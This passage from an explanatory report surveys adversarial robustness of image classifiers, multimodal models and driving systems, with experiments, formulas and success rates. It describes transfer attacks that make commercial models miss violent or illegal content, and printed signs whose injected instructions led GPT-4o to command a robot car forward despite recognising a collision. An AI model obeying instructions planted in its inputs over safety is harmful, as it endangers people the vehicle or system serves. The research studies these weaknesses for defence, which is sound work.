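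The conjecture is also hard to test properly. Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge that people's answers vary from one showing to the next and depend on what they have just seen, and that researchers can't obtain gradients from a brain. They concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether such examples exist. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that each person may have their own weaknesses, which stay hidden because nobody can easily search for them. KataGo had a weakness that similarly stayed hidden for years, until somebody trained an opponent to look for it.

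### Pictures built to divide classifiers

Researchers can also compare people with classifiers on generated pictures instead of altered photographs. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 pictures with an image generator. For each picture, they assigned a different class to each of two classifiers, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other. They then searched for generator settings that made each classifier more confident of its assigned class, trying 22 settings at a time for up to 500 rounds. When earlier researchers altered pixels directly, people often couldn't recognise the results if both classifiers were robust. The generator kept the pictures looking like objects, so people could give meaningful answers.

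The pictures covered all six pairings of four robust ImageNet classifiers, with eight classes in every combination. Ten people judged each picture, choosing between the two classes with no time limit and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Sixty-four people took part, and the researchers excluded four for careless answers.

Each classifier matched only about half of the participants' choices on the pictures meant to expose it, and uncertainty among the participants doesn't explain this. On pictures where all ten people agreed, the four classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the classifiers matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 93% of the time. A finer measure that accounts for how confident people and classifiers were showed a weak match for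 two of the four.

In the researchers' simulation, a classifier that shared people's judgement matched people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on the pictures built to expose it. None of the real classifiers came close, so one that shared people's judgement would have stood out.

These figures come from an attack on the classifiers but not on the participants. A better comparison uses pictures that the researchers built to make other classifiers disagree. The same four classifiers matched people on 64.6% to 72.0% of these pictures, and the 17 classifiers that had no part in making them did about as well, at 67.3%. That is 14 points, give or take about 2, below the rate at which participants agreed with each other. So perhaps half or more of the gap between classifiers and people in the first test arose because the pictures targeted the classifier being tested.

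The 17 classifiers agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, no more often than they agreed with people. Reznik and colleagues also found no sign that the more robust classifiers matched people better. But with only 17 classifiers, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so a weaker one could exist.

This is consistent with the classifiers' robust accuracy, because adversarial training doesn't directly teach them how to classify pictures unlike any photograph. One limitation of the experiment is that people had to choose one of two classes even if they thought a picture showed neither.

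### Damaged pictures

Fog, blur and faulty cameras damage far more pictures than attackers do, so an assessor also needs to know how people and programs cope with accidental damage. Shen and colleagues compared 7,718 people with 21 networks on 14 kinds of damage, with both groups choosing from 16 broad categories. They measured damage by how much visual information a picture had lost, and tested the full range from none to all. The older standard test for noise, blur and frost covered only a third to about three-fifths of that range, depending on the type of damage.

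The networks fell furthest behind people on blurred pictures. But the three best networks were more accurate than people on pictures with very heavy noise, above about 85% of the scale, where human accuracy falls quickly. People did equally well with different kinds of random noise, while the networks were less accurate with some kinds than others. An engineer who tests a network with one kind of noise therefore can't assume it will work well with another that looks the same.

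Wichmann and Geirhos describe an earlier comparison, from 2021, in which two of 52 networks beat people on average across 17 collections of altered pictures. The two studies are compatible, because the result depends on the kinds and amounts of damage the tester includes. Even the best of the 52 networks made mistakes on different pictures from people, and it agreed with people about which pictures were hard only half as well as people agreed with each other. Wichmann and Geirhos suggest that someone could therefore assemble one collection that people classify easily and networks get entirely wrong, and another on which networks do very well and people do badly.

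### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

A tester can favour either people or programs by choosing the pictures, so both should see the same ones, and the tester should choose them before knowing how either performs. A separate group of people should check what the altered pictures show. If the people being tested also decide which pictures are valid, as in the CIFAR-10 study, the score leaves out their own mistakes.

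People and networks also need the same choice of answers. Someone who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart will lose marks on a test with 1,000 categories but not on one with 16 broad ones. Shen and colleagues therefore converted each network's answer into one of the 16 categories that people had. They gave people a fifth of a second to limit the feedback between later and earlier stages of vision, which most image classifiers lack. That suits a scientist comparing a network with the first moments of human sight. A hospital should give radiologists their usual time, because it would be replacing people who can take a second look.

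The attack is the hardest thing to equalise between people and classifiers. One run of Reznik's search could try 11,000 pictures. Participants in that experiment took about six seconds over each picture, so a search aimed at one of them would last around 18 hours, and each answer would give much less information than a classifier's exact probabilities. Elsayed and colleagues came closer to equality by building pictures on one set of networks and showing them to people and to two other networks. The pictures fooled those two networks 57% to 89% of the time, but generally did not fool people who had time to look. This is good evidence that people resist this kind of attack better than networks do, especially as the researchers had adapted it to human eyes.

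An operator choosing between a program and a person may not want to test both with equal attacks. For example, an intruder can practise on a copy of a face-recognition system but not on a guard, so giving both the same number of tries would hide one of the guard's advantages. For this decision, the test should use the attacks that are feasible against each, even if the program then has to withstand many more.

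## Whether higher accuracy brings robustness

A classifier that makes fewer errors on ordinary pictures is not necessarily harder to attack, even though adversarial examples are themselves errors. A low error rate means only that errors are rare among ordinary pictures. An attacker who alters pictures looks for an error that a small change can produce, and such errors can exist even when the error rate is low.

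### From rare errors to nearby ones

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used pictures with random noise to study how the rarity of a classifier's errors relates to the distance to the nearest one. They considered noisy copies of a photograph, as in randomized smoothing, made with noise of standard deviation σ. If the classifier gets a share μ of the copies wrong, they asked, how far is a typical copy from the nearest picture that the classifier gets wrong?

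Imagine the set of all the classifier's errors, and let it grow outwards by a distance ε until it includes every picture within ε of an error. The set takes in more of the cloud as it grows. By a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the shape that takes in the least is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For that shape, growing by ε just moves the boundary ε closer to the centre of the cloud. So for errors of any shape,

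share of noisy copies within ε of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. The right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ). At least half of the noisy copies are therefore within that distance of an error:

median distance to an error ≤ −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

(The result is positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half.) For noise with σ = 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the limits are:

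| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Largest possible median distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

In a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 brightness values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. If a classifier gets 99% of the noisy copies right, a typical copy is about 0.23 from an error, more than 160 times closer than it is to the original photograph. A change of 0.23, spread evenly, alters each brightness value by about a seventh of one step on the 0–255 scale.

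The table also shows that improving the classifier does little to hinder an attacker. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the limit on the distance to an error. To allow a distance of about 1.5, equal to a change of 1/255 in every brightness value, the error rate in this noise would have to be below one in 10⁵¹, which is too low for anyone ever to check. Keeping errors rare in heavier noise helps more, because the limit is proportional to σ. A classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.5 could have a median distance of 1.16, but noise that heavy hides much of the picture.

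The theorem has two limitations. It concerns noisy copies, so it doesn't prove that the original photograph is near an error. And μ is the error rate in noise, which may be much higher than the rate on clean pictures. Ford and colleagues addressed the first limitation with experiments. For a classifier that only adds up weighted inputs, the formula gives the exact distance from the photograph to its nearest error. They tested the formula on real networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and most of its predictions were close. For example, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

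These results make adversarial examples less mysterious, because the networks' nearest errors were about as close as those of a linear classifier that failed equally often in noise. The results also give some support to the hope that better classifiers will be more robust, provided they are also better on noisy pictures. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved both accuracy in noise and resistance to attack, and training on noisy pictures moderately improved resistance to attack.

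However, eliminating errors on noisy pictures is hard. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of new ones, whereas an ordinary network gets 95% of clean pictures right. Robustness also did not carry over to every kind of damage. Adversarial training cut accuracy on pictures with very low contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, and it also lowered accuracy in heavy fog. An operator who used adversarial training to protect a road camera against tiny changes to its pictures might make it less accurate in bad weather.

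The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so it would also apply to a person who always gave the same answer to the same picture. If she misread 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies would be within 0.23 of a picture she would misread. Real people are less consistent, but the argument is a reason to take seriously Kriegeskorte's suggestion that people have hidden weaknesses of their own.

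### Features that are useful but fragile

The noise results leave open whether a developer can improve clean accuracy and robustness together. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this is impossible in one simple setting.

As an illustration of their model, suppose each input is equally likely to belong to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature, always +1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 for class +1 or −0.03 for class −1. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the class only 51.2% of the time.

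The sum of the weak features averages 300 for class +1 and −300 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 99.87% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the average sum for class +1 falls from 300 to −300, and the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

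No way of combining the features avoids the problem. After the attack, an input from class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1, so it looks exactly like an ordinary input from class −1 with a misleading strong feature. Misleading strong features occur in 5% of ordinary inputs, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four-fifths of those cases right. It can only do so by relying on the weak features when they conflict with the strong one, which makes it misclassify most attacked inputs. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

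The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that real photographs contain features of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues also found that robust networks learn different features from ordinary ones, which tend to agree better with human perception. They argue that an ordinary network is more accurate partly because it uses fragile patterns that a robust one has to ignore.

The first of two main objections is that the attack in this model doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, as *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues. In the numerical example, given the true probabilities, a typical attacked input is more than a million times more likely to belong to the other class than to its original one. The attacker has in effect changed the input's class, much as AutoAttack turned some CIFAR-10 pictures into recognisable objects of another class.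 If an input should keep its label only while that label remains the most likely one, the classifier is right to change its answer.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) instead questions whether real pictures resemble the model. If pictures of different classes are always more than twice the perturbation budget apart, no point is within the budget of two pictures from different classes. A classifier could then give every point within the budget of a picture that picture's label, making it both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Goodfellow's handwritten digits meet this condition when distance is the largest change to any one pixel. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports that standard image collections are well separated too, and concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

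This reply shows that a suitable classifier exists for the test pictures, but not that anyone can train one that also works on new pictures. The paper acknowledges that pictures of different classes may lie closer together than the test sets suggest, but says such pairs are probably rare. Measuring the distance between existing photographs is also an incomplete check on the labels, because an attacker can submit a picture that isn't one of them, including an invalid one that no longer shows its original class. A classifier that kept the old label for such an invalid picture would pass the test but disagree with people.

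The two results are therefore compatible. Accuracy and robustness must conflict when an attacker can reverse the most informative features within the allowed size of change. On the usual tests, a classifier could be both accurate and robust on most pictures, so the losses developers see probably come more from their training methods and limited data.

### What robust classifiers give up

Developers usually report the clean and robust accuracy of a new robust model, but seldom say how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. In the table, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

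| Test and largest change allowed | Robust models | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean accuracy | Mean clean accuracy of the ten most robust | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 53.44% | 87.49% | 93.65% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 91.79% | 93.80% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 32.12% | 66.61% | 74.87% | 96.08% |
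| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 46.69% | 73.12% | 77.94% | 91.00% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% against attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Without an attack, it misclassifies 6.4% of images, nearly 13 times the best ordinary model's 0.5%. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the collection date from 2024.

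Part of the difference exists because the best ordinary models use better designs and, in some cases, far more training data. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 with the straight-line limit, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches were approximate, though all 30 on ImageNet were exact. The ImageNet comparison may still understate the loss, because many of the ordinary models were trained with an older recipe that has since been improved.

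Among robust models, the most robust also tend to be more accurate on clean inputs. On all four tests, the ten most robust models had average clean accuracy about 2 to 8 points higher than the group as a whole. A better way of training robust models can therefore improve both measures, but making an ordinary model robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. So whether accuracy appears to bring robustness depends on whether the comparison includes ordinary models.

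Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy by combining models. One entry, MixedNUTS, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is within 4.3 points of the best ordinary model's, closer than any other robust model in the 8/255 group. But no robust model in any of the four groups matched the best ordinary model, and the smallest gap on ImageNet was 9.5 points.

### How far more computing would go

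If the losses come from training methods and limited data, larger models and more data should reduce them. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million computer-generated pictures, which also varied in quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts how performance changes with size:

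loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Loss is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and two of them depend on the quality of the pictures. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. With unlimited computing power and perfect training pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

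Progress towards that level would be extremely slow. Their best model, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, reached 73.71% after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations on 300 million generated pictures. They estimate that reaching human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many. Running that many operations would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

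This extends a formula far beyond the much smaller experiments it was fitted to, and the constants apply to one training method and one family of networks. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that developers need better methods and designs. They themselves beat the previous record with 20% less computing for training and 70% less for each use. The 75.28% in Bunzel's collection comes from a further modification of the same kind of network.

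Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied ordinary models at a much larger scale. They collected 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They altered ImageNet photographs with coloured geometric masks, pasted objects and random changes, and also tested the models on collections of damaged pictures and artistic renditions. These changes were mostly easy to see and not tailored to each model. The researchers calculated the success rate only from pictures that a model had classified correctly before the change.

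The success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. At the first rate, an 18,000-fold increase in data, from the smallest data set to the largest, would lower the success rate only from about 36% to 23%. Larger models also tended to have more training data (a correlation of 0.59), so neither figure isolates the effect of one factor.

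How developers chose the training data seemed to matter more than how much they used. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against the best model, DINOv2-G, which was trained on a carefully selected collection. Two SigLIP models came close, but with about 155 times as much data. Many models trained on pictures and captions gathered from the web did worse than expected for the amount of data they used.

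Zimmerli and colleagues also gave six people a small version of the test. Each person sorted 25 pictures at each of four levels of difficulty into ten very different classes, with no time limit. They averaged more than 93% correct at every level, even under the most opaque mask. Most of the five models often got much worse, starting with the easiest mask. The exception was a model trained on masked pictures. The 150 human answers per level are enough to show that people could still recognise the objects, but the test exaggerates the general human advantage because the researchers chose this mask for how well it worked against some of the models.

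Models trained on one mask pattern performed fairly well on masks with different shapes but not on masks with different colours, so this training was as narrow a defence as KataGo's.

### Attacks on commercial models in 2026

The largest models in commercial use are multimodal, meaning they accept pictures as well as text, and they can describe almost any photograph. This makes them a good test of whether broad ability alone brings robustness. Two recent studies attacked such models by altering a picture so that the model would describe a different one. For example, a model shown an altered photograph of an ostrich might describe people riding an elephant.

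In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested ten commercial models with altered versions of 1,000 photographs. They made the alterations without querying those models, and changed each brightness value by at most 16/255. The attack's average success rate was 77.1%, ranging from 62.3% to 85.7%. On 14 other widely used models, many of them smaller and open, the average was 81.7%. The commercial models were only slightly harder to fool on average, and some of the smaller models were harder to fool than most of the commercial ones.

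An attack counted as successful if another language model, comparing the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture, scored their similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score just above 0.5 means roughly that both descriptions have the same main subject but differ in viewpoint or leave out details. Some successes may therefore have been partial, and a few models described their picture as surreal or distorted. When Nie and colleagues raised the threshold, success rates fell, approaching zero for many models at the strictest settings.

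Larger changes to the images succeeded more often, too. On six of the commercial models, the average success rate was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. The largest of these limits is four times the one in the ImageNet comparison above. Nie and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but they did not report testing this on people under controlled conditions. Several of the models were light versions, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the rates may not hold for the full versions.

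Other measures don't depend on comparing descriptions. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about 300 pictures, and average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the originals to 16.1% on the altered versions. They also tested whether models could still recognise violent, sexual, shocking or illegal content. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. The detection result would be more useful to someone trying to get a banned picture past a moderation system, who only needs the model to miss the banned content, however it describes the picture.

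Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, a paper from October, reported similar rates for three commercial models at the same budget of 16/255. They used 100 pairs of pictures and a looser similarity threshold of 0.3. A check by people on 300 samples agreed with the automatic verdict 93.7% of the time. The researchers also counted how many of three keywords for the target picture the description mentioned or implied. These are the results when the attacker never queried the target:

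| Criterion for success | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.3 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| At least one of three keywords | 88% | 81% | 73% |
| At least two keywords | 35% | 26% | 24% |
| All three keywords | 19% | 16% | 10% |

The attack usually changed the general subject of the description but reproduced the details much less often. That could be enough to hide what a picture shows, but perhaps not to make the model report a particular thing. With 121 queries to the target model per picture, the rates under the similarity criterion rose to 97%, 85% and 70%. Keeping outsiders from querying these models would therefore have made only a small difference.

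Testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only existing attacks would again have been misleading, because two earlier attacks succeeded just 9% and 20% of the time in this study, while the new one succeeded 64% of the time. Rates also vary between laboratories. Nie and colleagues ran the attack that succeeded 9% of the time here against the same model, with the same budget and a stricter threshold, and it succeeded 42.8% of the time. The two groups used different pictures and different models to build the altered images, so their rates can't be compared directly.

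### Whether more reasoning helps

Many commercial models can use extra computing to reason before they answer. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that this made two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more resistant to various attacks. In many cases, though not all, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks. If the result held generally, an operator could make a model more robust by giving it more computing at the time of use, without the loss of accuracy that adversarial training brings.

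Higher accuracy has not reliably made models robust to altered pictures. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more effort did not consistently improve robustness. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. If each rate comes from about 100 pictures, as the round numbers suggest, chance could easily explain the six-point gap. This is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, but a large protective effect would probably have shown up.

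Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe their results on reasoning models as weaker. The success rates were 81% on OpenAI's o3, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking, and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on. Only Claude can be compared with the same model reasoning less, which had a rate of 64%. With 100 pictures, that difference is well within chance.

OpenAI's result may have been more encouraging because most of its tests used text. A model that reasons for longer can reread text and notice an instruction that doesn't belong there. But a multimodal model typically converts a picture into numbers before it begins to reason. If the alteration has made those numbers resemble the ones for an elephant, further reasoning may only add detail to the mistake. Researchers could test this explanation by letting a model crop, blur or re-photograph the picture while it reasons, which would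 give it new evidence, and then attacking it again with pictures designed to survive those steps.

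## Misclassification in vehicles and medicine

A commercial model that mistakes an altered photograph of an ostrich for people riding an elephant harms nobody until someone acts on the mistake. In a car, the classifier's output passes through several other parts of the system before it affects the brakes, and any of them may correct the error. In a hospital, the output usually goes to a doctor next.

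### From a wrong label to an accident

Suppose a car is approaching an altered stop sign at 30 miles an hour. A camera taking 20 frames a second captures the sign about 45 times over the last 30 metres. In each frame, the software has to find the sign and then classify it. A mistake in one frame matters little if the software tracks the sign from frame to frame, because a correct classification in another frame can make up for it.

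Other sensors help less with signs than with obstacles. Radar can detect a lorry crossing a junction but can't read the word on a stop sign. A stored map could give the car the locations of stop signs, but only if the carmaker has provided the map and kept it up to date.

Next, the planning software decides what to do. A car that has missed the sign may still brake for the lorry, and the lorry's driver may brake too. Planning can also introduce errors, as when Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then set off again too early. Finally, the car needs enough road left to stop.

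To see how much these later stages can absorb, suppose the sign stays hidden on half of all approaches, traffic is crossing on one in 20 of those, and nobody brakes in time on one in 10 of the rest:

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25%

The system would crash on one approach in 400. An altered sign stays up until somebody notices it, so a junction that 400 such cars cross each day would have about one crash a day.

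Multiplying the probabilities of failure at each stage gives too low a figure if the same attack defeats several stages, for example by making the planner ignore both the sign and the lorry. *A Taxonomy of System Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models* covers 21 papers in which attacks were judged by whether the whole vehicle failed, and traces how each failure developed from the altered input. Most of the best-known results concern only the first stage.

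### The stop-sign stickers

The most famous example comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017; conference publication 2018). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The classifier did so in every laboratory picture, taken from 15 combinations of distance and angle. It also did so in 84.8% of the frames sampled from smartphone video, filmed while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph. Similar stickers worked against a second classifier in 80% of the laboratory pictures and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

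The signs and the drive were real, but Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers themselves and knew their internal parameters. They did not test a production car. Neither classifier was more accurate than people. The second was 95.7% accurate on a modified version of the German traffic-sign test, on which people had averaged 98.84%.

The researchers also cropped each picture around the sign by hand, which a car's software would have to do itself. When they cropped less precisely, one classifier labelled the stickered stop sign as the intended speed limit only 70% of the time, and the other 60%. The classifiers still misread the sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, which is dangerous whatever the car takes it for.

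Other researchers replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A detector searches a whole scene for signs, so an attack has to work without anyone cropping the picture. Eykholt's team then reported that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. It reported that altered signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, though a result from one system couldn't show how common the weakness was.

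### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for a 2025 security conference. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four they tested, but all are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

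The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the software, and tested them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the attacks on two public models and relied on the attacks also working on the cars. Some cars recognise only one of the two signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model. The researchers ran each combination three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

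Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between models. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, and no attack hid a speed limit sign from any car.

The low rate is good evidence that published attacks generally don't work on production cars, but it is weaker evidence about any particular combination. An attack that succeeds 63% of the time has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. The tests also took place at 5 miles an hour, for safety, on the roof of a car park. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles an hour. The slow speed gave the software far more chances to detect the sign than it would have on a road, so the attacks might succeed more often in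 traffic.

The researchers then investigated why the attacks failed so often. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary tracking typically drops an object less than three seconds after losing sight of it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent every sighting that lasts long enough for the car to store the sign.

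Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues couldn't examine the cars' software, so they don't know why the attacks fooled only that car.

### How much one sighting helps

If an attack hides a sign in a share h of frames, independently from one frame to the next, and one sighting is enough for the car to remember it, the sign stays hidden over n frames with probability

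hⁿ

In Eykholt's drive-by test, the classifier misread the sign in about 85% of frames. If errors were independent between frames, the probability of misreading the sign in every frame would be 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% over 10 frames and 0.85³⁰ ≈ 0.8% over 30. A camera taking 20 frames a second records 30 frames in 1.5 seconds.

The result depends on how the car combines its frames. Eykholt's team expected a car to take a majority vote. With 10 independent frames and the same 85% rate, the attacker would win the vote about 99% of the time.

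The 0.8% is too optimistic because neighbouring frames aren't independent. They show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same angle, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. Suppose that on 80% of approaches the light suits the attack, which then hides the sign in 98% of frames, while on the other 20% it hides the sign in only 33%. The average is still 85%. But over 30 frames the sign stays hidden with probability

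0.8 × 0.98³⁰ + 0.2 × 0.33³⁰ ≈ 44%

The success of an attack depends on distance as well as light. Wang and colleagues printed the three attacks, photographed them outdoors, and measured how often each hid a stop sign from the research model it was designed to fool. They then estimated the chance that the sign would stay hidden for a car's whole approach, averaging over three speeds and assuming that a car needs between a twentieth of a second and one second to memorise a sign.

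| Distance from the sign | Attack from 2018 | Attack from 2019 | Attack from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimate for the whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

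A rough check on the 2019 attack is to multiply the six rates, assuming the car gets one look at the sign in each five-metre stretch. This gives 39%, close to the researchers' estimate. Both calculations treat the stretches as independent, so the true chance could be higher.

However, the last sightings may come too late to prevent an accident. At 30 miles an hour, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard needs about 20 metres to stop. Beyond 20 metres, the attacks from 2018 and 2019 hid the sign in practically every frame. Unless the car had seen the sign from more than 30 metres away, which the measurements don't cover, it would usually stop past the sign, even if the dashboard displayed the sign soon enough for the attack to count as failed. These were white-box attacks on research models, so production cars may do better.

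Memory also helps an attacker who wants a car to see a sign that isn't there. If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, it has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign in all five, but a 97% chance of making the car memorise a false one at least once. Wang and colleagues compared hiding and false-sign attacks from the same 2019 work on models that neither was designed for, and estimated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating one. A carmaker could require the car to detect a sign several times before storing it, but that would make real signs easier to hide.

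### Signs that give orders

Some experimental vehicles use a multimodal language model to decide what to do, and such a model can read any text in view. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) examines how signs with misleading instructions affect these vehicles. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's parameters, but must know the vehicle's general task and be able to test signs on the model beforehand.

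The researchers digitally added signs to images and asked two models to make decisions based on them. The models were GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and InternVL, a smaller open model. With GPT-4o, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action 81.8% of the time on DriveLM, a research system for driving. The rate was 72.8% when the task was to choose a roof for a drone's emergency landing. Press accounts, including The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, give 68.1% for the landing task, a figure the paper's current version no longer uses.

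The researchers also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car with another robot in its way, varying the lighting and the position of the signs. The attack succeeded if the model's output was to proceed. The table gives the share of wrong decisions without and with a sign. In the first two rows, the signs were tested on images that had not been used to design them.

| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL |
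|---|---|---|
| Driving decisions on images | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Drone landing on images | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than InternVL when there was no sign, but more when there was one. Burbano and colleagues suggest that signs affected GPT-4o more because it is better at reading text. If so, an improvement that makes a model more accurate in ordinary use can also make it easier to attack.

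Tracking over time would do little against these signs, because the words appear in every frame. In one test, GPT-4o identified a possible collision if the robot moved forward, but still instructed it to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. A separate emergency brake that responds only to distance could still stop a car.

In a flight simulator, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the dangerous one in 92% of runs with a sign. Height, angle and light changed during the flight. None of the experiments used a full-size car. As MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un'auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* points out, production cars use more specialised vision systems, so the results don't show that cars now on sale are vulnerable. They are more relevant to future vehicles in which a general-purpose model gives driving commands.

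People can read these signs too, and a human driver would be very unlikely to hit pedestrians because a sign said to go. A bystander who understood the sign might remove it, although signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in the researchers' examples.

### Misjudged distances

A car can identify an obstacle correctly and still brake wrongly if it misjudges the distance. Stereo vision estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them:

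distance = focal length × separation of the cameras / shift

If two cameras are 20 cm apart and have a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a car 10 metres ahead shifts by 20 pixels between their pictures. On a regular pattern, many points look alike, so the software may match a stripe in one picture to the next stripe in the other. The car appears to be 8 metres away if this error increases the measured shift to 25 pixels, or 13.3 metres away if it reduces the shift to 15.

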